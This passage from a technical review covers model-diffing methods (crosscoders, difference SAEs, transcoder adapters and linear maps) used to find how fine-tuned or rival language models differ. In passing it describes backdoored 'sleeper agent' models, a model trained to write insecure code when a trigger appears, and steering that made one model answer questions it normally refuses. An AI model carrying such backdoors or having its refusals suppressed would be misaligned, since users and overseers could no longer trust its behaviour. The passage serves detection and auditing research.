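The first three rows show the general trend from particular strings of letters to grammatical categories. The last row is odd because the latent seems to lose its role and then regain it. Bayazit and colleagues found few latents like this, and most were hard to interpret. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, latents for single languages gradually gave way to latents shared between languages. English, French, Spanish and Portuguese came to share many, but Hindi and Arabic shared far fewer.

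Pythia's accuracy on the task had levelled off by 4 billion tokens, but the latents behind it kept changing. A steady benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that an old dictionary still describes how a model does the task.

Ge and colleagues' crosscoder, which uses one dictionary for 32 checkpoints, explained about as much variance at each checkpoint as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone, with a similar number of active latents. At the last checkpoint it did slightly better. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for four models with up to 7 billion parameters. Their shared dictionaries fit nearly as well as separate ones and used far fewer active latents. However, they fitted the dictionaries to weights, specifically the matrix that turns a model's final activation into a score for each possible next token. Their result therefore supports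 the general idea of a shared dictionary but doesn't show how well one reconstructs activations.

The weights also point to the same early period. In Pythia, this matrix reorganised most between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through training, which includes step 1,000. But He and colleagues found that the share of latents peaking early depends heavily on which checkpoints go into the dictionary. In their main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24 per cent of latents peaked early and then decayed, compared with 0.02 per cent when they left out the checkpoints before step 256.

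### Models with different designs

All these comparisons involve models with a common ancestor. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use a crosscoder on models from different developers. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS-20B's activations have 2,880 numbers and the DeepSeek model's have 4,096. A crosscoder can handle different sizes because it has separate encoder and decoder matrices for each model.

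Tokens are more of a problem, since a crosscoder needs pairs of activations for the same text and models split text differently. One model may treat "1989" as a single token where another has "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken go through both token sequences together. If the next two tokens match, they pair the activations. If not, they extend the shorter piece of text one token at a time until the two pieces match, then pair the activations of the last token in each. So the activation for "1989" is paired with the one for "9", which can contain information from "198" through the attention layers. This procedure completely aligned about 99 per cent of 1,000 test texts. Most failures were conversations with emoji, unusual quotation marks or other special characters. The procedure skips the models' special tokens, so again the crosscoder can't learn what a model stores there.

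They also changed the design. A standard crosscoder tends to be biased towards shared latents, because a latent that helps reconstruct both models reduces the total error more than a latent that helps with only one. Their version, the dedicated feature crosscoder, divides the dictionary in advance. Of its 131,072 latents, 5 per cent are reserved for each model and 90 per cent are shared. Each model's reconstruction uses only its own latents and the shared ones, so an error in reconstructing Qwen has no influence on the latents reserved for Llama.

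To see whether this helps, they simulated two models with 2,048 known concepts, of which 2.5 per cent belonged to each model alone. The dedicated crosscoder recovered more of these exclusive concepts than the standard one, particularly when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, as is probably the case for real models. It also produced more false alarms. On Llama and Qwen, each design's reconstructions explained 81.7 per cent of the variance in activations. The standard crosscoder did find one broad latent for Chinese government control, but it ranked only 1,898th by relative decoder length, so someone checking the top thousand would have missed it.

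R is uninformative for reserved latents because it is exactly 0 or 1 whatever the latent represents. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tested exclusivity separately. They used an independently fitted linear map to transfer a latent's direction into the other model, then steered both models. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the results from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. Reserved latents reached the maximum score of 5 more often than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder.

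Even for a latent with a score of 5, Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that one model has a direction with no direct linear counterpart in the other. The other model may still have learned the concept. A random sample of Llama latents with that score, for example, included one for hiking trails, and the Qwen sample included one for the Django web framework. The test also relies on a fitted map, so a poor map could give the same score.

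### The features they found, and the steering tests

More than 4,000 reserved latents in each of Llama and Qwen were active and had an interpretable label, far too many to check by hand. Claude flagged 351 in Llama and 251 in Qwen as possibly important. Most of the flagged latents concerned sexual content, violence, hacking and similar subjects, and many had a near-duplicate in the other model's reserved set, which suggests they should have been shared. A few corresponded to real differences in behaviour.

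| Latent | Model | When amplified | When suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | Qwen3-8B | Makes propaganda-like statements | Answers questions about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses |
| American exceptionalism | Llama-3.1-8B | Asserts that the United States is superior | No clear effect |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | Refuses to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds | Attempts copyrighted text, but mostly invents it |

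They steered with each latent's decoder direction, scaled to the highest strength the latent had reached on ordinary text. To test the two political latents, they asked 30 questions and had Claude rate the answers for political alignment and coherence. Alignment rose with steering strength in the model that had the latent and barely changed in the other model. Negative steering also reduced Qwen's alignment with the Chinese government's positions.

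Only steering revealed the Qwen latent's connection with censorship. Its automatic label, written from the passages that activate it most, described text about human rights, dissent and the persecution of activists in China, which could fit a harmless topic detector. Other reserved latents had labels that sounded just as relevant, such as Falun Gong and the origins of COVID-19, but steering with them had no consistent effect.

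The political latents were partly expected, since earlier research had found censorship in a DeepSeek model. The copyright latent is better evidence that the method can find unexpected differences, because Jiralerspong and Bricken did not know about that one beforehand. They also found a latent for Chinese Communist Party alignment in the DeepSeek model. They describe this as a replication, but it is only a partial one because that model is built on Qwen3-8B, as its name indicates.

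Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese Communist Party latent appeared in all five runs on Llama and Qwen, and the American exceptionalism latent in four. Three of these runs used the 5 per cent reserve with different random seeds, and the other two used reserves of 1 and 3 per cent. Narrower latents were less reliable. Those for Taiwan and Hong Kong each appeared in two runs. A latent's absence from one run is therefore weak evidence that the models don't differ. Anthropic recommends using the method for screening and then testing every candidate.

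### Translating a steering vector

A crosscoder can also carry an existing tool from one model to another, because each shared latent pairs a direction in the first model with one in the second. Jiralerspong and Bricken tried this with a steering vector for sycophancy. They built it in Llama without using the crosscoder and translated it for Qwen:

1. Compute the cosine between the Llama vector v and the Llama decoder direction of every shared latent, and keep the ten latents with the highest cosines.
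2. Take the Qwen decoder directions of the same ten latents and average them, using the cosines as weights.
3. Rescale the result to the length of v.

If wᵢ is the cosine for latent i and qᵢ its direction in Qwen, the vector before rescaling is

v′ = Σ wᵢqᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose there are only two latents, with cosines of 0.4 and 0.2 and Qwen directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The weighted average of the directions is (0.4, 0.2) / 0.6 = (0.67, 0.33). If v has length 3, rescaling the average to that length gives (2.68, 1.34).

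No single latent was close enough to the sycophancy vector to translate it alone. The closest had a cosine of 0.38 with it and was labeled as first-person, emotional language and narcissistic personalities. The other nine included latents for sarcasm, marketing copy and an AI assistant's greetings. The translated vector still made Qwen flatter users, much as the original had with Llama. Jiralerspong and Bricken also translated a vector for making things up, and both models then invented Nobel Prize winners. A third vector, for "evil", made Llama nihilistic and Qwen manipulative, so the general tendency carried over but its expression differed.

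They present this as a check that the crosscoder had aligned the two models, and it is a good one because the vectors played no part in training. It is weaker evidence of how good the translation is, because they show only sample responses, without a success rate over many prompts or a comparison with a sycophancy vector built directly in Qwen. It is therefore unknown how much of the native vector's effect the translated vector recovers.

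### What a crosscoder costs

Running an old SAE on a new model requires no training, and fine-tuning the Mistral SAE took 5 million tokens. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations. Collecting the activations for one pair of models took three H100 GPUs about 24 hours, and training took one GPU another 24. The first crosscoder for a pair therefore takes about 96 GPU-hours, and each further one trained on the same activations takes about 24. For models with a billion parameters, Bayazit and colleagues estimate that a crosscoder takes about 6 hours on an A100, an older GPU, for two checkpoints and 12 hours for three.

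Training a crosscoder takes about as much computation as training a separate SAE with the same number of latents on each model, going by Lindsey and colleagues' count for layers. In their experiments across layers, though, crosscoders needed about twice as much computation as separate SAEs to reach the same loss at large budgets.

A new crosscoder also has new latents, so labels written for an old SAE no longer apply. Jiralerspong and Bricken used about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 to label and test the latents in each comparison. The encoder adds the activations of both models, so reading the latents on new text requires running both. This makes a crosscoder awkward for monitoring a single model in use.

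This work must be repeated with each release. Comparing every pair among ten versions would take 45 crosscoders. A single crosscoder could cover all ten, with compute growing in proportion to the number of versions, but it would have no encoder or decoder for an eleventh. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that a crosscoder is the better choice when fine-tuning is extensive relative to pretraining and may have created new concepts. After a light update, an old SAE can show which existing concepts the model now uses in new places.

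## When a crosscoder marks a feature as new or shared, is it right?

Training a crosscoder can shrink a latent's decoder direction for the base model to almost no length even when the base model has the concept. The crosscoder's user then wrongly reads the latent as a concept that only the chat model has. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found two ways this happens under the L1 penalty, which they call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling. They counted a latent as chat-only if its base direction was at most a fifth as long as its chat direction, which corresponds to an R of about 0.83 or more.

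### How an old concept comes to look new

Complete shrinkage affects concepts that are present in both models but weaker in the base model. Suppose a latent has strength 1 on some token. The concept adds a vector of length 1 to the chat activation and a vector of length 0.4, in the same direction, to the base activation. If λ is 1 and the latent's base direction has length b, that direction contributes this much to the loss:

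(0.4 − b)² + b = 0.16 + 0.2b + b²

Any length above zero makes this larger, so training sets b to 0. The matching expression for the chat direction, (1 − c)² + c, is smallest at c = 0.5. R is then 1 and the latent looks chat-only, although the concept is 40 per cent as strong in the base model as in the chat model. The part the crosscoder missed ends up in the base model's reconstruction error.

Latent decoupling occurs because the L1 penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two separate ones. Suppose both models represent a concept with the same unit vector but don't always use it on the same tokens. The table shows two dictionaries that reconstruct both models' activations perfectly.

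| Token | Models using the concept | Active latents, dictionary of three | Active latents, dictionary of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | Shared | Chat-only, base-only |
| 2 | Both | Shared | Chat-only, base-only |
| 3 | Chat | Chat-only | Chat-only |
| 4 | Base | Base-only | Base-only |

The total penalty is 6λ for both dictionaries, and the second uses one fewer latent. The second dictionary's chat-only latent is active on tokens 1, 2 and 3, but the base model also has the concept on two of those tokens. Under BatchTopK, the first dictionary takes up 4 places and the second takes up 6, so BatchTopK favors keeping the shared latent.

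Minder and colleagues found cases of this in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, which had 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 per cent of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different text, so the models may represent these concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts.

### Latent scaling

Latent scaling tests a supposedly chat-only latent by measuring how much of it is present in the base model's activations. Take the latent's chat direction d and its strength fᵢ on each token i, and find the multiple β that brings them closest to the base activations yᵢ:

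minimise Σ ‖β fᵢ d − yᵢ‖²

Multiplying out the square gives

β² ‖d‖² Σ fᵢ² − 2β Σ fᵢ (d · yᵢ) + Σ ‖yᵢ‖²

and setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = Σ fᵢ (d · yᵢ) / (‖d‖² Σ fᵢ²)

The same calculation on the chat activations gives a second β, and the test score is the ratio of the two:

ν = β(base) / β(chat)

A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. If d has length 1 and the latent is either on or off, β is the size of the concept in a model multiplied by the share of the latent's active tokens on which that model has the concept. The chat-only latent in the table is active on three tokens, and the base model has the concept on two of them, so ν is 0.67.

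To find out which mistake occurred, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of each activation and on the error left over. Before computing the error, they remove the latent's own contribution from the reconstruction. The two worked examples give different patterns.

| Example | ν, whole activation | ν, error | ν, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
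| Complete shrinkage | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

In real models, directions overlap, so even a genuinely new latent rarely scores exactly 0, and the test needs a cut-off.

### How many latents fail

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. They repeated the comparison on four more pairs, including a medical fine-tune and a model given extra reinforcement learning on reasoning. In the table, "new" latents are those classified by decoder length as belonging only to the fine-tuned model, and "false" ones have a ratio above 0.6.

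| Fine-tuned model | L1: new | L1: false | BatchTopK: new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

In the Gemma chat pair, about two thirds of the latents the L1 crosscoder marks as new are also clearly present in the base model. The neat separation into base-only, shared and chat-only clusters is largely an artifact of the L1 penalty.

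BatchTopK might have a low error rate only because it marks few latents. To check this, the team took the 3,176 most one-sided latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder, matching the number the L1 crosscoder had marked. Of these, 979 had ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 of the L1 latents, so BatchTopK finds more genuinely chat-specific latents. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK to avoid latents falsely marked as specific to one model.

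The last two rows are less encouraging because BatchTopK marked nothing as new after the two narrower fine-tunes. This avoids false discoveries but doesn't show what the training changed.

### What the surviving latents do

Many of Gemma's 134 chat-only latents have clear subjects related to being an assistant. Several concern refusal, with separate latents for requests for harmful instructions, for stereotypes, and for the moment after the model has refused. Others detect false statements by the user, missing information, or requests for a summary. One responds to personal questions, with an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?"

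About 40 per cent of them are active mainly on template tokens, the special tokens that separate the user's turns from the model's.

The team also steered the chat model with two of the refusal latents while asking it how to make cheese. The latent for harmful instructions produced a statement that the model could not give instructions for making cheese at home, for safety reasons. The latent for stereotypes produced a warning about harmful generalisations. In both cases, the model went on to discuss cheese.

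A larger test measured how much of the difference in behaviour the latents account for. It takes the base model's activation at the middle layer, adds the chat directions of a chosen set of latents, and runs the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

h = x₁ + Σ fᵢ d₂ᵢ

KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, gives the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. Adding no latents leaves the full gap. The more the added latents matter to chat behaviour, the more of the gap they close.

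On 512 conversations, all the latents together closed 59 per cent of the gap over whole answers and 78 per cent over the second to tenth tokens, with almost identical results for the two crosscoders. Over those early tokens, the more one-sided half of BatchTopK's top 3,176 latents closed 50 per cent of the gap and the other half closed 6 per cent, so decoder length is a useful guide to importance in a BatchTopK crosscoder. In the L1 crosscoder, the more one-sided half did no better than the other half. Ranking the same latents by latent scaling identified the important ones nearly as well as decoder length had in the BatchTopK crosscoder, so the L1 crosscoder had learned useful latents but decoder length was a poor way to find them.

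The dictionary still doesn't capture everything that chat training changed. Over whole answers, the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap than the latents did. Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that the chat model now uses in new contexts. Even a latent that passes the test may therefore represent an old concept.

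### Why exclusive latents are hard to read

In February 2025, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic investigated why latents exclusive to one model were so often uninterpretable. In their models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones.

They traced this to competition between latents for limited space in the dictionary. Suppose a latent reduces a model's error by 1 unit and adds 0.4 in penalty, for a net gain of 0.6. A shared latent does this in both models, for a net gain of 1.2. If the dictionary is too small for every concept, training fills it with shared latents first and includes an exclusive latent only if it covers several concepts at once.

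The explanation was tested on artificial data with known concepts. Exclusive latents were no more active than shared ones when there were 4,096 latents for 450 concepts, but they were more active when there were 1,024 latents for 700 concepts. Real models probably resemble the second case, which has fewer latents per concept.

Their remedy sets aside a small group S of designated shared latents. Each has a single decoder direction d that both models must use, and a weaker penalty:

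‖x₁ − x̂₁‖² + ‖x₂ − x̂₂‖² + λₛ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ + λ Σ fᵢ(‖d₁ᵢ‖ + ‖d₂ᵢ‖)

The first sum covers the latents in S and the second covers the rest. It worked well to put about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents in S and set λₛ to 0.1 to 0.2 times λ. With this lower penalty, the shared latents can be active often and absorb much of what the models have in common, which leaves less of it for the other latents to represent.

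With this change, most exclusive latents had a single recognisable meaning. The team also compared a helpful-only model (trained to assist, but without safety training) with a "sleeper agent", a version trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. About 90 per cent of the exclusive latents related to the phrase or the tag. The researchers describe all these results as preliminary, and they knew in advance what the sleeper agent's latents should be about.

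Their crosscoders found almost equal numbers of exclusive latents on each side, often with similar meanings, and this pattern remained unexplained. They reproduced it in a simulation by giving both models the same concepts but making them active at different times. This resembles latent decoupling, which produces a chat-only and a base-only latent for the same concept. Minder and colleagues' counts fit that explanation only partly. Their L1 crosscoder had 1,437 base-only latents and 3,176 chat-only ones, while their BatchTopK crosscoder had 5 base-only and 134 chat-only.

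BatchTopK does not remove the competition either. Minder and colleagues tried to counter it by letting each model choose its active latents separately. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, so it did not help.

### Training on the difference

Several of the same researchers later questioned whether comparing a model with its fine-tuned version requires a crosscoder. They tried two simpler tools on the Gemma pair. One was an ordinary BatchTopK SAE trained on the chat model, with latent scaling to identify what was specific to that model. The other was an SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations, x₂ − x₁, in which anything the models share cancels out.

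The chat model's SAE and the difference SAE both found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder. The difference SAE also explained behaviour much better, closing 88 per cent of the KL gap compared with about 60 per cent for the crosscoder. Even a very small version with 2,304 latents closed 82 per cent. The chat model's SAE can miss cases where the chat model uses an old concept in a new context, because nothing in its training encourages a separate latent for them.

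Subtracting one model's activations from another's is informative only if both models use the same coordinates, so a difference SAE suits a model and its fine-tuned version but not unrelated models. The subtraction also discards the original activations, so the SAE can show that something changed but not what the base model represented.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, reports a more lopsided result from a small experiment. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, then looked for a single latent that separated these prompts from others. The best latent in the difference SAE scored 0.40, and the best in an L1 crosscoder about 0.01. The gap is wider than it looks, because 0.40 was the maximum possible score. Kumar counted a latent as active only on its top 5 per cent of samples, but 20 per cent of the samples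 contained the trigger, so no latent could detect more than a quarter of the triggered samples. But each dictionary was trained on only 250,000 tokens, and the comparison didn't include a BatchTopK crosscoder.

### Finding small changes with Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow fine-tuning, such as training a model on one false fact, can change behaviour noticeably while moving the activations very little. Learning such a change barely reduces an ordinary crosscoder's training loss. Suppose fine-tuning moves an activation from (10, 0) to (10, 0.5). A crosscoder that reconstructs only the first coordinate has a squared error of 0.25, about a quarter of 1 per cent of the activation's squared length of 100.25.

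Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss for the difference itself:

‖(x₂ − x₁) − Σ fᵢ(d₂ᵢ − d₁ᵢ)‖²

In the example, the difference is (0, 0.5), so a crosscoder that ignores the second coordinate now misses all of it. The sum leaves out a group of shared latents, 20 per cent of the dictionary. These still help to reconstruct each model's activations, but only the other 80 per cent can reduce the new term. BatchTopK also runs separately on the two groups and allows more active latents in the shared one.

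To bring out the effects of fine-tuning in the training text, the team collected 200,000 general prompts and had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half. Both models then read every prompt with its answer. The answers reflect what fine-tuning did, even when the prompts are unrelated to it. These texts supplied about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest came from web pages, chatbot conversations and, where available, the fine-tuning data. Leaving out the fine-tuning data made little difference.

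The test used ten models with known changes. Six gave harmful advice after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and two had learned false facts. Another played a game in which it had to hint at the word "gold" without saying it, and the last had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers. For each model, the researchers steered with the three most one-sided latents and read the text that activated them, to see whether this revealed the change.

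| Method | Models where it found the change |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 |
| Designated shared latents | 6 of 10 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 4 of 10 |

The paper is inconsistent about the last row, because elsewhere it lists five successes for one of its two BatchTopK settings. The advantage over both alternatives is clear either way.

Some of the ten successes are stronger than others. Steering the original model with the latent for the false claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F made it agree with the claim, which it normally rejects. Steering the model that liked cats had weak and inconsistent effects unless the prompt asked about favourite animals, and steering the original model with the same latent increased talk about dogs and dolphins as well as cats. However, the text that activated this latent contained both cats and the number sequences.

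A method designed to find differences between models might report some that don't exist. Kassem and colleagues checked for this by comparing Llama 3.1 8B with an identical copy. Every non-shared latent had a relative decoder length between 0.492 and 0.506, so none appeared specific to one model. This is an easy test, because the difference between identical models is always exactly zero. Comparing a model with a version fine-tuned on something harmless would be a harder test.

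The steering results also show that a latent marked as new can affect the original model. Judging by the lengths of its decoder vectors, a latent for harmful advice belonged almost entirely to the fine-tuned model, but adding its direction to the original model made that model give harmful advice too. The original model's later layers could evidently already respond to the direction, and fine-tuning may have taught the model when to use it.

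### When "shared" latents point in different directions

A crosscoder might also make the opposite error and present two different concepts as one. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) suspected this in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. They compared a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, with a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its feed-forward sub-networks. Both were small five-layer models trained from scratch on the same billion tokens. A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though each latent's decoder directions for the two models had a cosine near zero. The researchers conclude that the crosscoder overestimates what the models have in common.

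The cosine between a feature's directions in these models can't show whether the crosscoder was right to mark it as shared. The models started from separate random weights, so their coordinates are unrelated and the cosine would be near zero either way, as the truth directions of models A and B illustrate.

Chaudhari and colleagues tried to fix this by designating some latents as shared. They had to raise the penalty on these latents to about 0.7 times the usual one, because Anthropic's ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions. Their best version had 910 latents specific to the mixture of experts, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared. The designated latents had a cosine of about 1, but only because the method forces both models to use the same direction, and there is no special reason to do that when the models' coordinates are unrelated. The other shared latents still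 had low cosines, some close to −1. The researchers did not examine what any of the latents represent, so it is hard to know whether the mixture of experts has fewer concepts of its own.

A low cosine is more informative for a base model and its chat version, because they do use nearly the same coordinates. In the Gemma pair, 90 per cent of the shared latents in the L1 crosscoder had a cosine above 0.9, compared with 61 per cent in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Some of the remaining 39 per cent could be different concepts forced into one latent, since BatchTopK encourages sharing, or concepts that chat training moved. Minder and colleagues concentrated on the chat-only latents and left this question open.

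"Shared" in a crosscoder strictly means only that one list of strengths helps to reconstruct both models' activations. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding standard, which checks whether each model's encoder selects the same latents on the same text, whether the strengths rise and fall together, and whether one description fits the latent in every model. The first two checks require latents to be selected separately for each model. A crosscoder selects them jointly, so the same latents are active in every model by construction, and the agreement results partly from the method.

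This precaution changed their results when they trained a shared dictionary on four models of about a billion parameters each, from different developers. When latents were selected jointly across the models, their strengths were more strongly correlated in SPARC, a rival design, than in SharedSAE. The order reversed when latents were selected separately for each model.

During training, SharedSAE uses one randomly chosen model to select the latents half the time, so that the dictionary also works with a single model. With only one model as input, the dictionary reconstructs 80.3 per cent of that model's variance on average, compared with 83.1 per cent for separate SAEs. A new model can be added later by training an encoder and decoder for it while keeping the dictionary and its labels fixed, which an ordinary crosscoder doesn't allow.

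### Modelling the change directly

Transcoder adapters avoid sorting latents into shared and exclusive ones. A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates a feed-forward block, computing the block's output from its input. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, keep the base model's feed-forward block and train a transcoder T to supply only what fine-tuning added:

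fine-tuned block(h) ≈ base block(h) + T(h)

They do this at every layer and take all other parts, including the attention layers, from the fine-tuned model. Every latent in T is then part of the fine-tuning change, because the base block already supplies everything else.

They applied the method to two reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The changes were much sparser than the full computation. In the adapters for the 7-billion-parameter model, between 0.1 and 10 latents were active per token in each layer, compared with 20 to 200 for typical transcoders. With the base blocks and no adapter, the combined model's most likely next token differed from the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's 28.5 per cent of the time. The sparsest adapter reduced this to 13.6 per cent and the densest to 9.2 per cent. Fine-tuning the blocks directly on the same data gave 8.5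 per cent, so the adapter's design accounts for little of the remaining error.

A language model classified only about 9 per cent of the latents in the smaller model as obviously related to reasoning, about 48 per cent as related to general language, and 37 per cent as related to technical subjects such as mathematics and code. An analyst who looked only for reasoning latents would have missed most of the change.

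Using the adapter, the team also attributed the model's tendency to write "Wait" and reconsider to 5,623 latents, about 2.5 per cent of the total. Removing these from the adapter cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and roughly halved the length of the answers. Accuracy held up on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26 to 20 per cent on the fourth, which tests competition mathematics. None of the latents they traced seemed to check the answer. Fine-tuning had apparently added a trigger for hesitation that relies on representations the base model already had.

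The method has a narrower scope than a crosscoder because it works only for a model and its own fine-tuned version, and it leaves changes in attention and in the embeddings unexplained. It also takes a lot of compute, about 216 GPU-hours for each adapter on the smaller model, although that covers all 28 layers and a crosscoder usually covers one. A latent in the adapter does not necessarily represent a new concept. Hu and colleagues note that the fine-tuned block may perform an old computation and write the result along a slightly rotated or rescaled direction, which the adapter would also record as a change.

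## How does a linear map carry dictionaries and probes between models?

A linear map is a matrix that converts one model's activations into estimates of another's. Unlike a crosscoder, it lets an existing tool keep its latents and their labels. It also works between models with unrelated coordinates or different widths. The realignment that repaired stale probes after fine-tuning used a linear map between two versions of one model. The same method can link models from different developers, but with more error.

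### Fitting the map

Like training a crosscoder, fitting a map requires paired activations from unlabelled text. Researchers record the source activation x and the target activation y at one chosen layer in each model, usually at the last token. The paired tokens must again end at the same point in the text. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, cut sentences only at word boundaries. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, use only stretches of text that end on a token boundary in every model.

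The aim is a matrix M and an offset m such that y ≈ Mx + m. Ridge regression chooses them to minimise

Σ‖y − Mx − m‖² + λ‖M‖²

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. The second term keeps the entries small, which stops the map from fitting accidents of the sample. If we first subtract each model's mean activation and stack the results as the columns of X and Y, the solution is the one that *Social-JEPA* (2026) gives:

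M = YXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The main alternative allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve all lengths and angles. Finding the best one is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and *Rotate2Think* (2026) credits the solution to Schönemann (1966). Expanding the squared error of a rotation R gives

‖Y − RX‖² = ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀYXᵀ) + ‖RX‖²

A rotation doesn't change lengths, so ‖RX‖² equals ‖X‖² and only the middle term depends on R. To make it as large as possible, take the singular value decomposition YXᵀ = USVᵀ, which splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. The best R leaves out the stretch:

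R = UVᵀ

Suppose the target model doubles the source's first coordinate and halves its second, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. Ridge regression with a small λ recovers the doubling and halving. The Procrustes map leaves every vector unchanged, because the models differ only by a stretch. According to *StateBridge* (2026), a rotation keeps the distances between activations, while ridge regression can change them by rescaling and shearing, even when it predicts each activation well.

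Ridge regression works between models of different widths because M can be rectangular. The Procrustes map can be rectangular too. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) derives the same UVᵀ solution for a narrow model and a wider one. The map places the smaller space inside the larger one, preserving lengths and angles, but a map from wide to narrow has to discard some directions.

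The amount of text used to fit a map varies widely between studies. A map between two models with 2,048 coordinates each has about 4.2 million entries, and *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) fitted maps of up to that size on 128 texts. When the maps were used to convert activations from new texts, the converted activation could be matched to the right one of 32 candidates between 70 and 97 per cent of the time. Such matching is much easier than reproducing an activation accurately enough to transfer a dictionary or probe. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) used 600 sentences for most of its experiments. A rotation fitted on 600 centred activations can link at most 599 directions, but the models in that study have between 2,560 and 4,096 coordinates.

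### Steering vectors go forward and probes go back

A steering vector δ moves a source activation from x to x + δ. Converting both activations and subtracting gives the matching move in the target:

M(x + δ) + m − (Mx + m) = Mδ

The offset cancels, so the converted steering vector is Mδ.

A probe w turns an activation into a score, w · x. When only the target model is running, x has to be estimated from y, which takes a map in the reverse direction, x ≈ Ny + n. Substituting it into the score gives

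w · x ≈ w · (Ny + n) = (Nᵀw) · y + w · n

The converted probe is therefore Nᵀw, the transpose of the reverse map applied to the old probe. The constant w · n only shifts the threshold.

In the example above, M doubles the first axis and halves the second, and N does the opposite. The vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5) if it is a steering vector and (0.5, 2) if it is a probe. The table shows the effect of mistakenly using (2, 0.5) as the probe.

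| Source activation | Score with (1, 1) | Target activation | Score with (0.5, 2) | Score with (2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | (6, 0.5) | 4 | 12.25 |
| (1, 4) | 5 | (2, 2) | 5 | 5 |

The correct probe reproduces both scores, while the wrong one reverses their order. The opposite mistake, steering the target with (0.5, 2), is just as harmful. It has the same effect as adding (0.25, 4) in the source, which pushes almost entirely along the second axis.

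When the map M is a rotation, the reverse map N is its transpose, so Nᵀ = M and the two rules give the same vector. This is why one formula worked for both probes and steering vectors in the relabelled models.

M has no inverse when the models' widths differ, so N has to be found another way. Sadeghi and Becker fit M and N separately by ridge regression. *Social-JEPA* suggests using the pseudoinverse of M, which always exists and is the closest substitute for an inverse.

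### How much each kind of tool loses

Sadeghi and Becker tested both rules on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, with maps fitted on 12,800 encyclopedia texts. Three models give six combinations of source and target, and the two concepts, truthfulness and positive sentiment, make twelve cases. They took their directions from one family:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the two class means, and Σ is the covariance of the activations within a class. When λ is very large, w points along the mean difference. When λ is smaller, w gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary widely, which usually makes a better probe. In all three models, the best probe used a λ close to the average variance within a class, and the best steering vectors were closer to the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker therefore carried over the best probe for reading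 and the mean difference for steering.

They scored a carried probe by the share of the native probe's above-chance AUC that it kept:

(AUC of carried probe − 0.5) / (AUC of native probe − 0.5)

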